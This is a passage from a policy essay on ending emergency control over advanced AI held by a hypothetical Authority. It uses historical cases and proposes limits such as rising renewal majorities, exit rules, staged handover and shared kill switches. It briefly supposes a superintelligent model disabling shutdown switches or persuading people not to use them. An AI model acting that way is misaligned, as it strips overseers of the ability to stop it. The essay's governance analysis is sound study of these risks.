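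The harm falls on people whom few voters see. Police have arrested more than 80,000 people, and Bukele said in 2024 that the authorities had released about 8,000 who were innocent. Like the patients at Dannemora, a harmless man in a Salvadoran prison cannot show that he would have been harmless at home. Almost nobody who could stop the renewals has a reason to try. Bukele's party controls the legislature that decides whether the danger remains. It removed the constitutional judges in 2021 and later abolished presidential term limits.

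El Salvador is therefore a good example of emergency powers whose harms are hidden and whose results seem to justify keeping them. But it doesn't help much in understanding how a leader who sincerely believes such powers are necessary would reason, because Bukele has gained so much from the policy that nobody can separate his fear of gangs from his interest in power.

AI could make the problem of success worse. Salvadorans remember gang violence and can compare it with life now. But if the Authority prevented every disaster from the beginning, nobody would have seen the danger it claimed to be holding back.

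### France and the deadline that failed

On November 13, 2015, terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris. President François Hollande declared a state of emergency that night under a 1955 law passed during the Algerian War. The police could search homes and confine people to their neighborhoods without a judge's prior approval. Such an emergency lapses after 12 days unless parliament extends it, and parliament extended this one six times.

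French ministers gave a new reason for nearly every extension of the state of emergency. They cited the risk of further attacks, then the European football championship and the Tour de France, and later the presidential election. Each reason was sensible, but a large country always has some important event coming up.

On July 14, 2016, Hollande announced that the emergency would end on July 26. That evening a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Within a week parliament had extended the emergency for six months. The Authority's directors fear most a visible disaster like this just as they announce a handover. It is hard to imagine any democratic leader keeping to the date after such an attack.

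The Nice attack happened while the state of emergency was in force, so it was evidence both that terrorism remained dangerous and that the emergency powers did not reliably stop it. Public debate naturally focused on the danger. Directors who saw a disaster happen while they were in control could make the same mistake by raising *g* but not *h*.

The emergency ended on November 1, 2017, under a new president, Emmanuel Macron. A law passed just before then put milder versions of several powers into ordinary law and required a judge's approval for home searches. Parliament made these powers temporary at first, then permanent in 2021. Supporters could say that this put the powers under better control, critics could say that the emergency had merely continued under another name, and both would be partly right. The Authority could "end" in the same way if its mandate lapsed but a permanent agency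 kept its staff, models and most of its authority.

The French case shows how visible risks and fear of blame can push leaders to keep emergency powers. It also shows some drift in whom the powers were used against. Before the Paris climate conference in late 2015, the government put 24 climate activists under house arrest, on the grounds that the police were too busy with terrorism to handle violent protests as well. Hollande did not run for another term, and his successor ended the emergency, so the case doesn't show a leader who believed he was indispensable.

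### The atomic bomb

The closest technological parallel to emergency control of AI is US control of nuclear weapons, which began in 1945, when no other country had them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about the weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, unless the government decided otherwise. Only the president could decide to use them. Truman had claimed that authority in August 1945, after the bombing of Nagasaki, partly to take it away from the military, so presidential control was at first a restraint.

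The United States offered to give up its monopoly on nuclear weapons. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, and the United States would have disposed of its bombs once inspections and penalties were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each government had good reason to distrust the other, and each proposed a sequence that would have left the other exposed for longer. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

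Secrecy also led an ally to develop nuclear weapons. British scientists had helped build the bomb, but the 1946 law shut Britain out, and in 1947 its government secretly decided to make its own. Cutting off partners to prevent a technology from spreading can give them a reason to develop it themselves.

The historian Garry Wills argues in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the wartime emergency never really ended, and that the secret Manhattan Project became the model for the government that followed. If the president might have to launch a nuclear strike within minutes, the country is always on the edge of war, and presidents can use that to justify secrecy and unilateral action in matters unrelated to the bomb.

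In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), Elaine Scarry, a professor of literature, argues on constitutional grounds that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy and that the United States should get rid of them. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and a conventional war also needs the consent of many thousands of soldiers, but nuclear weapons let one person kill millions without the approval of either. Scarry also objects to the claim that an emergency leaves no time to think, since people can deliberate in advance about what to do.

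Both arguments are strongest in explaining how the power became permanent. Taiwan's leaders eventually had to pass a bill, and American presidents at least have to sign a yearly notice, but nobody has to renew presidential control of nuclear weapons. Wills probably attributes too much to the bomb, since the Cold War would have produced spying and secrecy anyway. Defenders of presidential control can reply that the Soviet threat was real and that an enemy might attack a country whose leaders needed a week to respond.

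The record since 1945 is somewhat reassuring about *k*, the yearly chance of permanent misrule. More than a dozen presidents have had sole authority over weapons that could end civilization, and voters and term limits have still removed them. But nuclear weapons are almost useless for governing. A president can't use them to watch officials, replace reluctant soldiers or manage an economy, and thousands of people have to cooperate to keep the arsenal working. Advanced AI might do all three jobs and need far fewer people to run it, so 80 years without a nuclear dictatorship is weak evidence about how high *k* would be for the Authority.

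### Do crises ratchet government power upward?

The economist Robert Higgs gave the best-known general account in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that government grows quickly in a crisis and shrinks only partly afterwards. Agencies find new purposes, people who benefit from programs defend them, and the public gets used to things it would once have resisted. In 1943, for example, Congress made employers withhold income tax from wages to help pay for the war, and employers still withhold it today.

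The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule deny that any such general ratchet exists. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they point out that American governments lifted most wartime restrictions on civil liberties once the wars were over. After two world wars and the Cold War, Americans had more freedom of speech than in 1914, which is hard to explain if every crisis reduces it. Posner and Vermeule also ask why emergency powers should only grow, when the same voters, courts and legislators could cut them back. And if a power outlasts a crisis, the government may have needed it all along.

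The two sides partly measure different things. Higgs mostly counts programs, agencies and the scope of government, while Posner and Vermeule look mostly at civil liberties. The American emergencies partly support each side, since most of the older ones ended while the total rose from four to 43. Taiwan is hard to fit into a simple ratchet, because its people ended up far freer than before the emergency.

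Posner and Vermeule expect ordinary institutions to take power back when the danger fades, as American courts and legislatures often have. Those institutions can do this only while they remain stronger than whoever holds the emergency powers, which may not be the case if the holder controls advanced AI.

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have studied whether stronger emergency powers work by comparing emergency provisions across countries. About nine in ten constitutions contain such provisions. In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), they found that the more these provisions favor the executive, the more people die in natural disasters of a given severity. This surprised them, and they think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. They also found more damage to human rights where an emergency is easier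 to declare.

These are correlations, and countries that give their leaders sweeping powers may also have worse hospitals or more corrupt officials. Earthquakes and floods also differ from AI, because dividing control of a rescue effort among several groups doesn't make another disaster more likely. The result counts against assuming that a more powerful holder of emergency powers will be a safer one, but it doesn't settle the ratchet dispute, because it concerns what governments do during emergencies, not how long they keep the powers.

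### Can emergency powers do lasting good?

Emergency powers may not be as bad as this history makes them sound. The law professors Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos argued in *Emergency Powers for Good* that governments can sometimes use them legitimately to improve society, not only to restore what existed before. During recent crises, for instance, the European Union used emergency powers to roughly double its budget and speed up its climate policy.

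In *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, Chachko and Linos set a strict test for emergency measures. The measures must have broad agreement across parties and institutions, must not fall unfairly on vulnerable groups, and must have a time limit. Of their three main American examples, only President Bush's 2008 rescue of the car industry passes. It had the support of the incoming president and leaders of both parties. President Trump's border wall and President Biden's cancellation of student debt fail.

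In *Unlawful Actions for Good*, Schmidt and Kimbrell reject the whole theory, which they see as an argument for a benevolent dictator. They work for the foundation of Americans for Prosperity, a libertarian advocacy group. They object that crises themselves create agreement, because frightened people support measures they would normally resist and critics fear looking disloyal. They also doubt that the car rescue had broad support, since the Senate had just refused to pass one. They add that a measure meant to transform society cannot really be temporary, because its effects will outlast the agreement that justified it.

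Chachko and Linos answer that their protections for vulnerable groups and their time limits guard against agreement driven by fear, and that their test applies only to stable democracies where courts review government actions. This is a fair defense of their theory, but it limits how far the theory can support the Authority. Governments would create the Authority after a serious accident, when people were most afraid and readiest to agree. The Authority would also affect who knew how to train the strongest models even after its mandate ended.

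The test also checks for agreement when a measure begins. The Authority might have wide and well-founded support in its first year, but that would not show whether its tenth extension was justified. Even repeated votes may not be enough. El Salvador's legislature extends the state of exception almost unanimously each month, but the measure would probably fail Chachko and Linos's test because poor young men bear most of the burden and judges have little independence. The Authority might also fail if no court could overrule it.

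## Which limits could answer the argument for staying

The Authority's founders could write several limits into its mandate, such as a court with power to overrule it. A limit works on sincere directors only if it removes a step of their argument, because directors who still accept every step will look for a way around the rule. The table lists seven limits and how a director who fears a catastrophe might reply to each. As before, *g* is the yearly chance of a catastrophe after a handover, *h* is the yearly chance of one under the Authority's control, and *k* is the yearly chance that control becomes permanent misrule.

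| Limit | What it takes away | A frightened director's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry unless others renew | The presumption that control continues when people are unsure | Letting it lapse would be reckless too |
| A larger majority for each renewal | The assumption that last year's reasons are enough this year | The danger is growing, so renewal should get easier |
| Exit conditions fixed in advance | The claim that any remaining danger justifies staying | Nobody foresaw this new danger |
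| An outside judge of the danger | The directors' power to rely on their own estimates | Outsiders can't understand the evidence |
| Handover in stages | The belief that a handover is a single, irreversible gamble | The early stages went well because we were still in charge |
| Training of successors | The belief that nobody else can do the job | They aren't ready yet |
| Protection from prosecution | Private fear that directors mistake for public danger | The next government will break its promise |

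### Control that ends unless other people renew it

The Authority's mandate already lapses after a year unless its directors vote to extend it. This is a weak limit because the directors only have to persuade themselves. The US National Emergencies Act has the same flaw, since the president can renew an emergency alone and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to stop it.

In February 2019, President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that the House voted 248 to 181 and the Senate 53 to 36 to end the emergency, but it continued because neither majority reached two-thirds. If the emergency had needed majority approval in Congress to continue, the same votes would have ended it.

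Cato wants new emergencies to expire within 20 days unless Congress approves them, and to require another vote for each further year. The ARTICLE ONE Act, a Senate bill, would allow 30 days. According to Schmidt in *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*, the bill cleared committees in both chambers in December 2024 with only one vote against, but nobody reintroduced it in the next Congress.

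The 2019 version of the bill also had a large gap because it exempted emergencies under the main economic sanctions law, which presidents have used for more than 90% of modern declarations. The Authority's founders could make the same mistake by exempting "urgent security measures", because the directors could describe almost anything they did that way.

Even a legislature's vote can become a formality, as *Permanent Emergency* describes happening in Israel, where parliament can renew the state of emergency every year. Legislators voting on the Authority would hear a frightening briefing and then have to choose between keeping everything and ending everything. Andrew Boyle of the Brennan Center has suggested a better procedure for economic sanctions, in which Congress would renew all the programs together once a year but could remove any one of them by a simple majority. The same procedure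 would let legislators free AI models designed for medical research while keeping the limit on the largest training runs.

### Renewals that get harder each time

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, proposed a stricter rule in his 2004 essay *The Emergency Constitution*. He expected terrorist attacks to recur and feared that each one would leave people with fewer freedoms. Under his plan, a president could act alone for a week or two while the legislature met. A simple majority could then approve two months of emergency powers. The next two months would need 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later renewal 80%. Opposition parties would control the committees that oversee the emergency, so that legislators would not depend on the government for their facts.

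Each extension could require more votes than the last, so that an argument strong enough to win the first extension wouldn't automatically win the tenth. Suppose 20 governments vote independently on whether to extend an authority's emergency control of AI. Each votes to extend 90% of the time when extending is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, because fear makes them lean toward extending. If 11 votes are enough, a wrong extension passes about 76% of the time. If 16 are needed, a wrong extension passes about 5% of the time, and a right one still passes about 96% of the time.

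Those figures assume that the governments make their mistakes independently. After an accident, they would all be frightened by the same pictures and briefing, and could all make the same mistake, whatever the threshold. Requiring rising majorities also works only where a real opposition exists. El Salvador's nearly unanimous extensions would easily pass Ackerman's 80% test.

The directors could object that some governments may vote against renewal for bad reasons. Once renewal needs 16 votes, five governments that want to build superintelligence themselves could end the Authority's control by voting no. The harm they could do depends on what the rules allow after control lapses. The directors could also object that renewal should get easier because AI gets more dangerous as it improves. This objection is weaker, because if the evidence of danger gets stronger, it should also persuade more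 governments to vote for renewal.

Ackerman's timetable would also need to be longer. It requires an 80% majority after about six months, too soon for anyone to learn much about controlling advanced AI. Raising the required majority once a year would leave time for research and still make it much harder to win approval for a fifth year than for a first.

### Two exit rules for the Authority

Writing the conditions in advance stops the directors from changing the goal later, but the choice of goal still matters. The mandate could require the Authority to hand over control when no risk of catastrophe remains, or when outsiders judge that *g* − *h* has fallen below *k*. The second rule is a simple form of the handover comparison. It treats permanent misrule as equal in badness to any other existential catastrophe and ignores the ordinary drawbacks of control.

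In this invented example, the outsiders put *h* at 0.2% and *k* at 0.1% throughout. Because the Authority trains successors, *g* falls by 0.05 percentage points a year until it settles at 0.2%.

| Year | *g* | *g* − *h* | Hand over when no risk remains | Hand over when *g* − *h* is below *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 0.30% | Stay | Stay |
| 2 | 0.40% | 0.20% | Stay | Stay |
| 4 | 0.30% | 0.10% | Stay | Stay |
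| 5 | 0.25% | 0.05% | Stay | Hand over |
| 30 | 0.20% | 0% | Stay | Handed over in year 5 |

The first rule never ends the Authority's control. In the thirtieth year, the world would be no more dangerous without the Authority than with it, but the directors must stay because some risk remains. Under the second rule, the Authority keeps control for five years, and counting the ordinary drawbacks of control would shorten that by only one year.

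A condition that sounds reasonable can amount to a demand for zero risk. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recommends that a US government project require its engineers to make a *safety case* before each major step with a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the step is safe. This is a sensible condition for training a dangerous model. But if a handover also required a safety case, the Authority might stay for as long as it would under the first rule, because Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet make a full one for models far more advanced than today's.

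Nuclear regulation shows that a safety standard can be strict without requiring zero risk. As Hastings-Woodhouse notes, US reactor designers must show that the expected frequency of large core meltdowns is below one in 10,000 years. Engineers can try to meet that standard without having to prove that a meltdown is impossible, which nobody can do.

The directors could object that *g*, *h* and *k* are guesses, but so are the estimates behind a decision to stay. A more serious weakness is that the Authority can keep the second rule from triggering by training no successors, so the rule must come with a duty to train them.

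The directors will sometimes be right that a new danger has made the old conditions obsolete. The mandate could therefore let the outside judge tighten them, but only after publishing the reason, and never at the directors' request in the last weeks before a vote.

### Who should judge the danger?

Hastings-Woodhouse gives one of the more detailed descriptions of such a judge. She assumes that the US government has put all AGI development under its direct control, and proposes seven safety features for the project. One is a board of technical experts that would have to approve training a larger model or giving a model more access. Congress would give the board's decisions legal force, and the riskiest steps would need more than a simple majority. She suggests basing it on the board that oversees US nuclear weapons facilities, which has up to five members, no more than three from the same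 party.

A separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint and have no part in deciding how to respond. People who manage a risk have to decide how much danger to accept, and they may then bias their estimates to fit that decision. A 1983 report by the US National Research Council warned about this but did not recommend separate staff, because the two groups might stop talking. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks AGI is dangerous enough to justify separate teams, with weekly meetings between them.

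For the Authority, these experts would help correct *g* and *h*, but not *k*, because the board would judge only technical safety and the paper leaves the concentration of power outside its scope. The paper advises leaders to plan for the project's end-state from the beginning, but none of the seven features would make the project expire or hand over control. Ackerman's rising majorities were meant to make emergency power harder to keep. The closest rule in the paper applies to emergency pauses in the work. Any technician could stop a training run, but a longer pause would need approval from more senior people.

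So the Authority needs someone else to judge *k*, and a court is the obvious candidate. The legal scholars Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin argue that reforming American emergency powers requires both new laws and strong, "nondeferential judicial review", according to Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026). Judges would then decide for themselves whether the facts justify the powers. Courts have often been reluctant to do that in security matters, and the Authority's directors would urge the same caution, saying that judges don't understand AI and that the evidence is too secret to show them. Closed hearings and technical staff employed by the court would largely answer these objections.

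Independent judges, like the directors, will be publicly blamed if they end the Authority's control and a disaster follows. Dividing the decision may help, because nobody would then have to make all of it alone. One group could estimate the risks and publish them, and a rule written years earlier could determine whether the control continues.

### A treaty with an end date

In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, the philosopher MacAskill (2026) drafted a treaty with an end date. The United States would lead a coalition of democracies in building AGI. Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement.

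The treaty text in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes itself as "the basis of an interim arrangement". Members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, whether AGI had arrived. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The fixed year is useful because it would apply even if a holder of emergency control argued for years that AI still fell short on some task.

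The clause sets a deadline for agreeing on something new but includes no rule for what happens if the members fail to agree. The United States would have 52% of the votes, and amending the treaty would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The other members therefore could not change the treaty without American support. If a definitive arrangement counted as an amendment, a US government that liked the interim terms could refuse to replace them. MacAskill offers the draft as unfinished and probably wrong in its details, and this gap would be easy to fill. For example, the US share could fall by ten percentage points for each year that passed after the deadline without an agreement.

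MacAskill took the idea from the satellite consortium Intelsat, whose history appears in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes. The interim rules guaranteed it at least 50.5% but also required it to call a conference on permanent terms. Talks began in 1969, and the new agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40%. The American company managing the system handed that job over gradually, finishing in 1979.

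In Intelsat, the United States was the dominant partner and gave up control on terms it had agreed to beforehand. But it wanted to win over other countries during the Cold War and needed ground stations on their territory, while a holder of superintelligence might not need anyone's cooperation. Intelsat's talks also took four years. If members of an AGI project waited until AGI arrived to start negotiating, and their talks took as long, they would finish with only a year to spare.

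MacAskill's treaty and Hastings-Woodhouse's safety features would work better together. The treaty would add the end date that the safety features lack, and the safety features include people who could measure the danger as that date approached, which the treaty barely addresses.

Officials might also use emergency powers over AI long before either kind of project existed. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that growing fear of an AI catastrophe could make such powers normal before any emergency has happened. If governments grant a power because of something that might happen, no event marks the end of the danger, so they need to write the exit conditions at the start.

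Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a speech to the Senate on December 2, 2026 (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). The speech had no legal effect, because only a president can declare a national emergency. Sanders wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence by law, and he plans to reintroduce his bill in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. Whatever the bill's merits, it is safer than an emergency declaration in one respect, because Congress has to debate it, while a president can declare and renew an emergency alone.

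### Making a handover less of a gamble

The directors are most afraid when they imagine giving up all control in one day. A handover in stages avoids this and also produces evidence. For example, the Authority could start by capping everyone else's training runs at MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, then raise the cap tenfold each year. After three years, outsiders could train models at 10²⁷ FLOP, the level where MacAskill's treaty would begin to require approval. At first, outsiders would have to keep the weights at monitored sites so that the Authority could still step in after a near miss.

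A holder can stall a staged handover by declaring each stage inconclusive. The directors might say that the first stage went well only because the Authority was watching. To prevent this, each stage should begin on its date unless the outside judge finds a specific failure, such as a theft of weights. More efficient training methods could also make 10²⁴ FLOP more dangerous than it was when the founders wrote the schedule. That would be a good reason for the judge to slow the schedule, provided the judge also set a new date.

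Directors who train successors can still keep finding them unready. In a fair test, some of the Authority's own staff would answer the same questions as the trainees, and the examiners wouldn't know whose answers they were marking. If the trainees catch 85% of the dangerous models and the Authority's staff catch 87%, the directors would have little reason to call the trainees unready.

A promise not to prosecute the honest mistakes that departing directors disclose should not extend to theft or violence. The directors might doubt even a generous promise, with some reason. Augusto Pinochet left Chile's presidency in 1990 protected by an amnesty and still in command of the army, but British police arrested him in London in 1998 on a Spanish warrant. Few people regret his arrest, since his government had tortured and killed thousands, but a future holder of emergency power could conclude from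 it that leaving is never safe. A promise written into the Authority's founding treaty, and binding on every member's courts, would be more credible than one offered by a nervous government in the final week.

### What if the holder ignores every limit?

None of these rules can remove a holder that nobody can resist, and Forethought doubted that such a holder would keep even its promises of openness. The best reply is to limit the holder's power before it becomes overwhelming, using physical as well as legal limits. MacAskill's treaty would put half of the project's computing power outside the United States. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centers. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founding member one part.

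MacAskill mentions *Shamir's secret sharing* as a way to divide such a secret. In its simplest form, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each member receives a different point elsewhere on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one member learns nothing about the secret, but any two members can draw the line through their points and see where it crosses the axis. With a more complicated curve, the project could require six of the nine founding members to cooperate.

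These measures have weaknesses. A data center has to assemble the weights to run the model, so whoever controls the building might copy them. A superintelligent model might disable the switches or persuade people not to use them. A frightened government might shut the project down in the middle of a real emergency. The kill switches that lawmakers want for AI raise the same problem. Lawfare's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* warns that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use them and when that would be justified. MacAskill thinks the United States might refuse to give other countries such switches, and mentions a milder version in which each member could destroy only its own chips.

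Dividing control among several governments may also prevent the holder from becoming autocratic in the first place. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) suppose that any one democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to rule as an autocrat. If four leaders had to conspire, the chance that all four would want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. But this figure holds only if the leaders' chances are independent, and an economic crisis or a popular ideology could affect all of them at once. One reader of their note recommended designing the system to survive several simultaneous failures, which seems wise.

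A rule can restrain sincere directors even if nobody could enforce it. The directors who hid nine safety reports could tell themselves that a "security hold" broke no important rule, but they would find it much harder to believe that a mandate ending on June 30 was still in force on July 1. Their engineers and guards would also know the mandate had ended, and the Authority needs at least some of them to keep coming to work. That protection weakens as AI takes over their jobs, which is a reason to set the first end date early.

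### What if the date comes at the worst moment?

A limit strong enough to end control can also end it when people need it. In *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, Schwab (2026) gives the example of a Kentucky governor who declares an emergency after destructive storms and has 30 days to respond, unless the legislature meets and grants more time. If the part-time legislature doesn't act, both the state's response and federal aid will stall. Schwab argues that most of the limits American states put on governors after COVID-19 cripple crisis response without making governors more accountable.

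As an invented example, suppose *k* is 0.4%, *h* is 0.2%, and *g* is 0.5% in a normal year but 1.5% in one year out of ten. With the earlier values for the size of each loss, handing over in a bad year instead of waiting another year adds a net 0.85 to expected loss. A fixed date has a one-in-ten chance of falling in a bad year, so it adds 0.085 on average. Each normal year that the directors stay too long adds 0.15, so the fixed date is better if they would otherwise overstay by more than about seven months. But if *g* jumps to 10% in a bad year, the fixed date is better only if they would overstay by more than six years. People who expect sudden, extreme dangers from AI therefore have good reason to dislike a fixed date.

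The rule can be less rigid without giving the decision back to the directors. The outside judge could allow one 90-day extension if a particular event, such as a theft of model weights, had made a handover much more dangerous that month. Any longer extension would need the next larger majority. After the attack in Nice, a 90-day extension instead of a six-month one would have covered the immediate danger and brought French legislators back for another vote when they were calmer.

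The founders can also choose what happens when the mandate lapses. If a lapse lets a dozen developers start training at once, the directors can present every vote as a choice between themselves and chaos. If a lapse instead stops everyone, including the Authority, from training stronger models until governments agree on what comes next, five governments that voted against the Authority because they wanted to build superintelligence would gain nothing by ending its mandate. The directors would lose their program if they failed to prepare a handover that others could accept.

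Inspectors would have to enforce such a freeze, but they would not need powerful AI of their own. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes developing inspection technology outside the core AGI project, because the technology is less sensitive than the models and other countries could help. Inspectors who can find a hidden data center but have no superintelligence would be much less able to impose permanent misrule. A freeze could also last too long, and it would delay medicines and leave existing models open to theft. It would therefore need an expiry date too, but wrongly extending it would probably do less damage than wrongly leaving the strongest models with the Authority.
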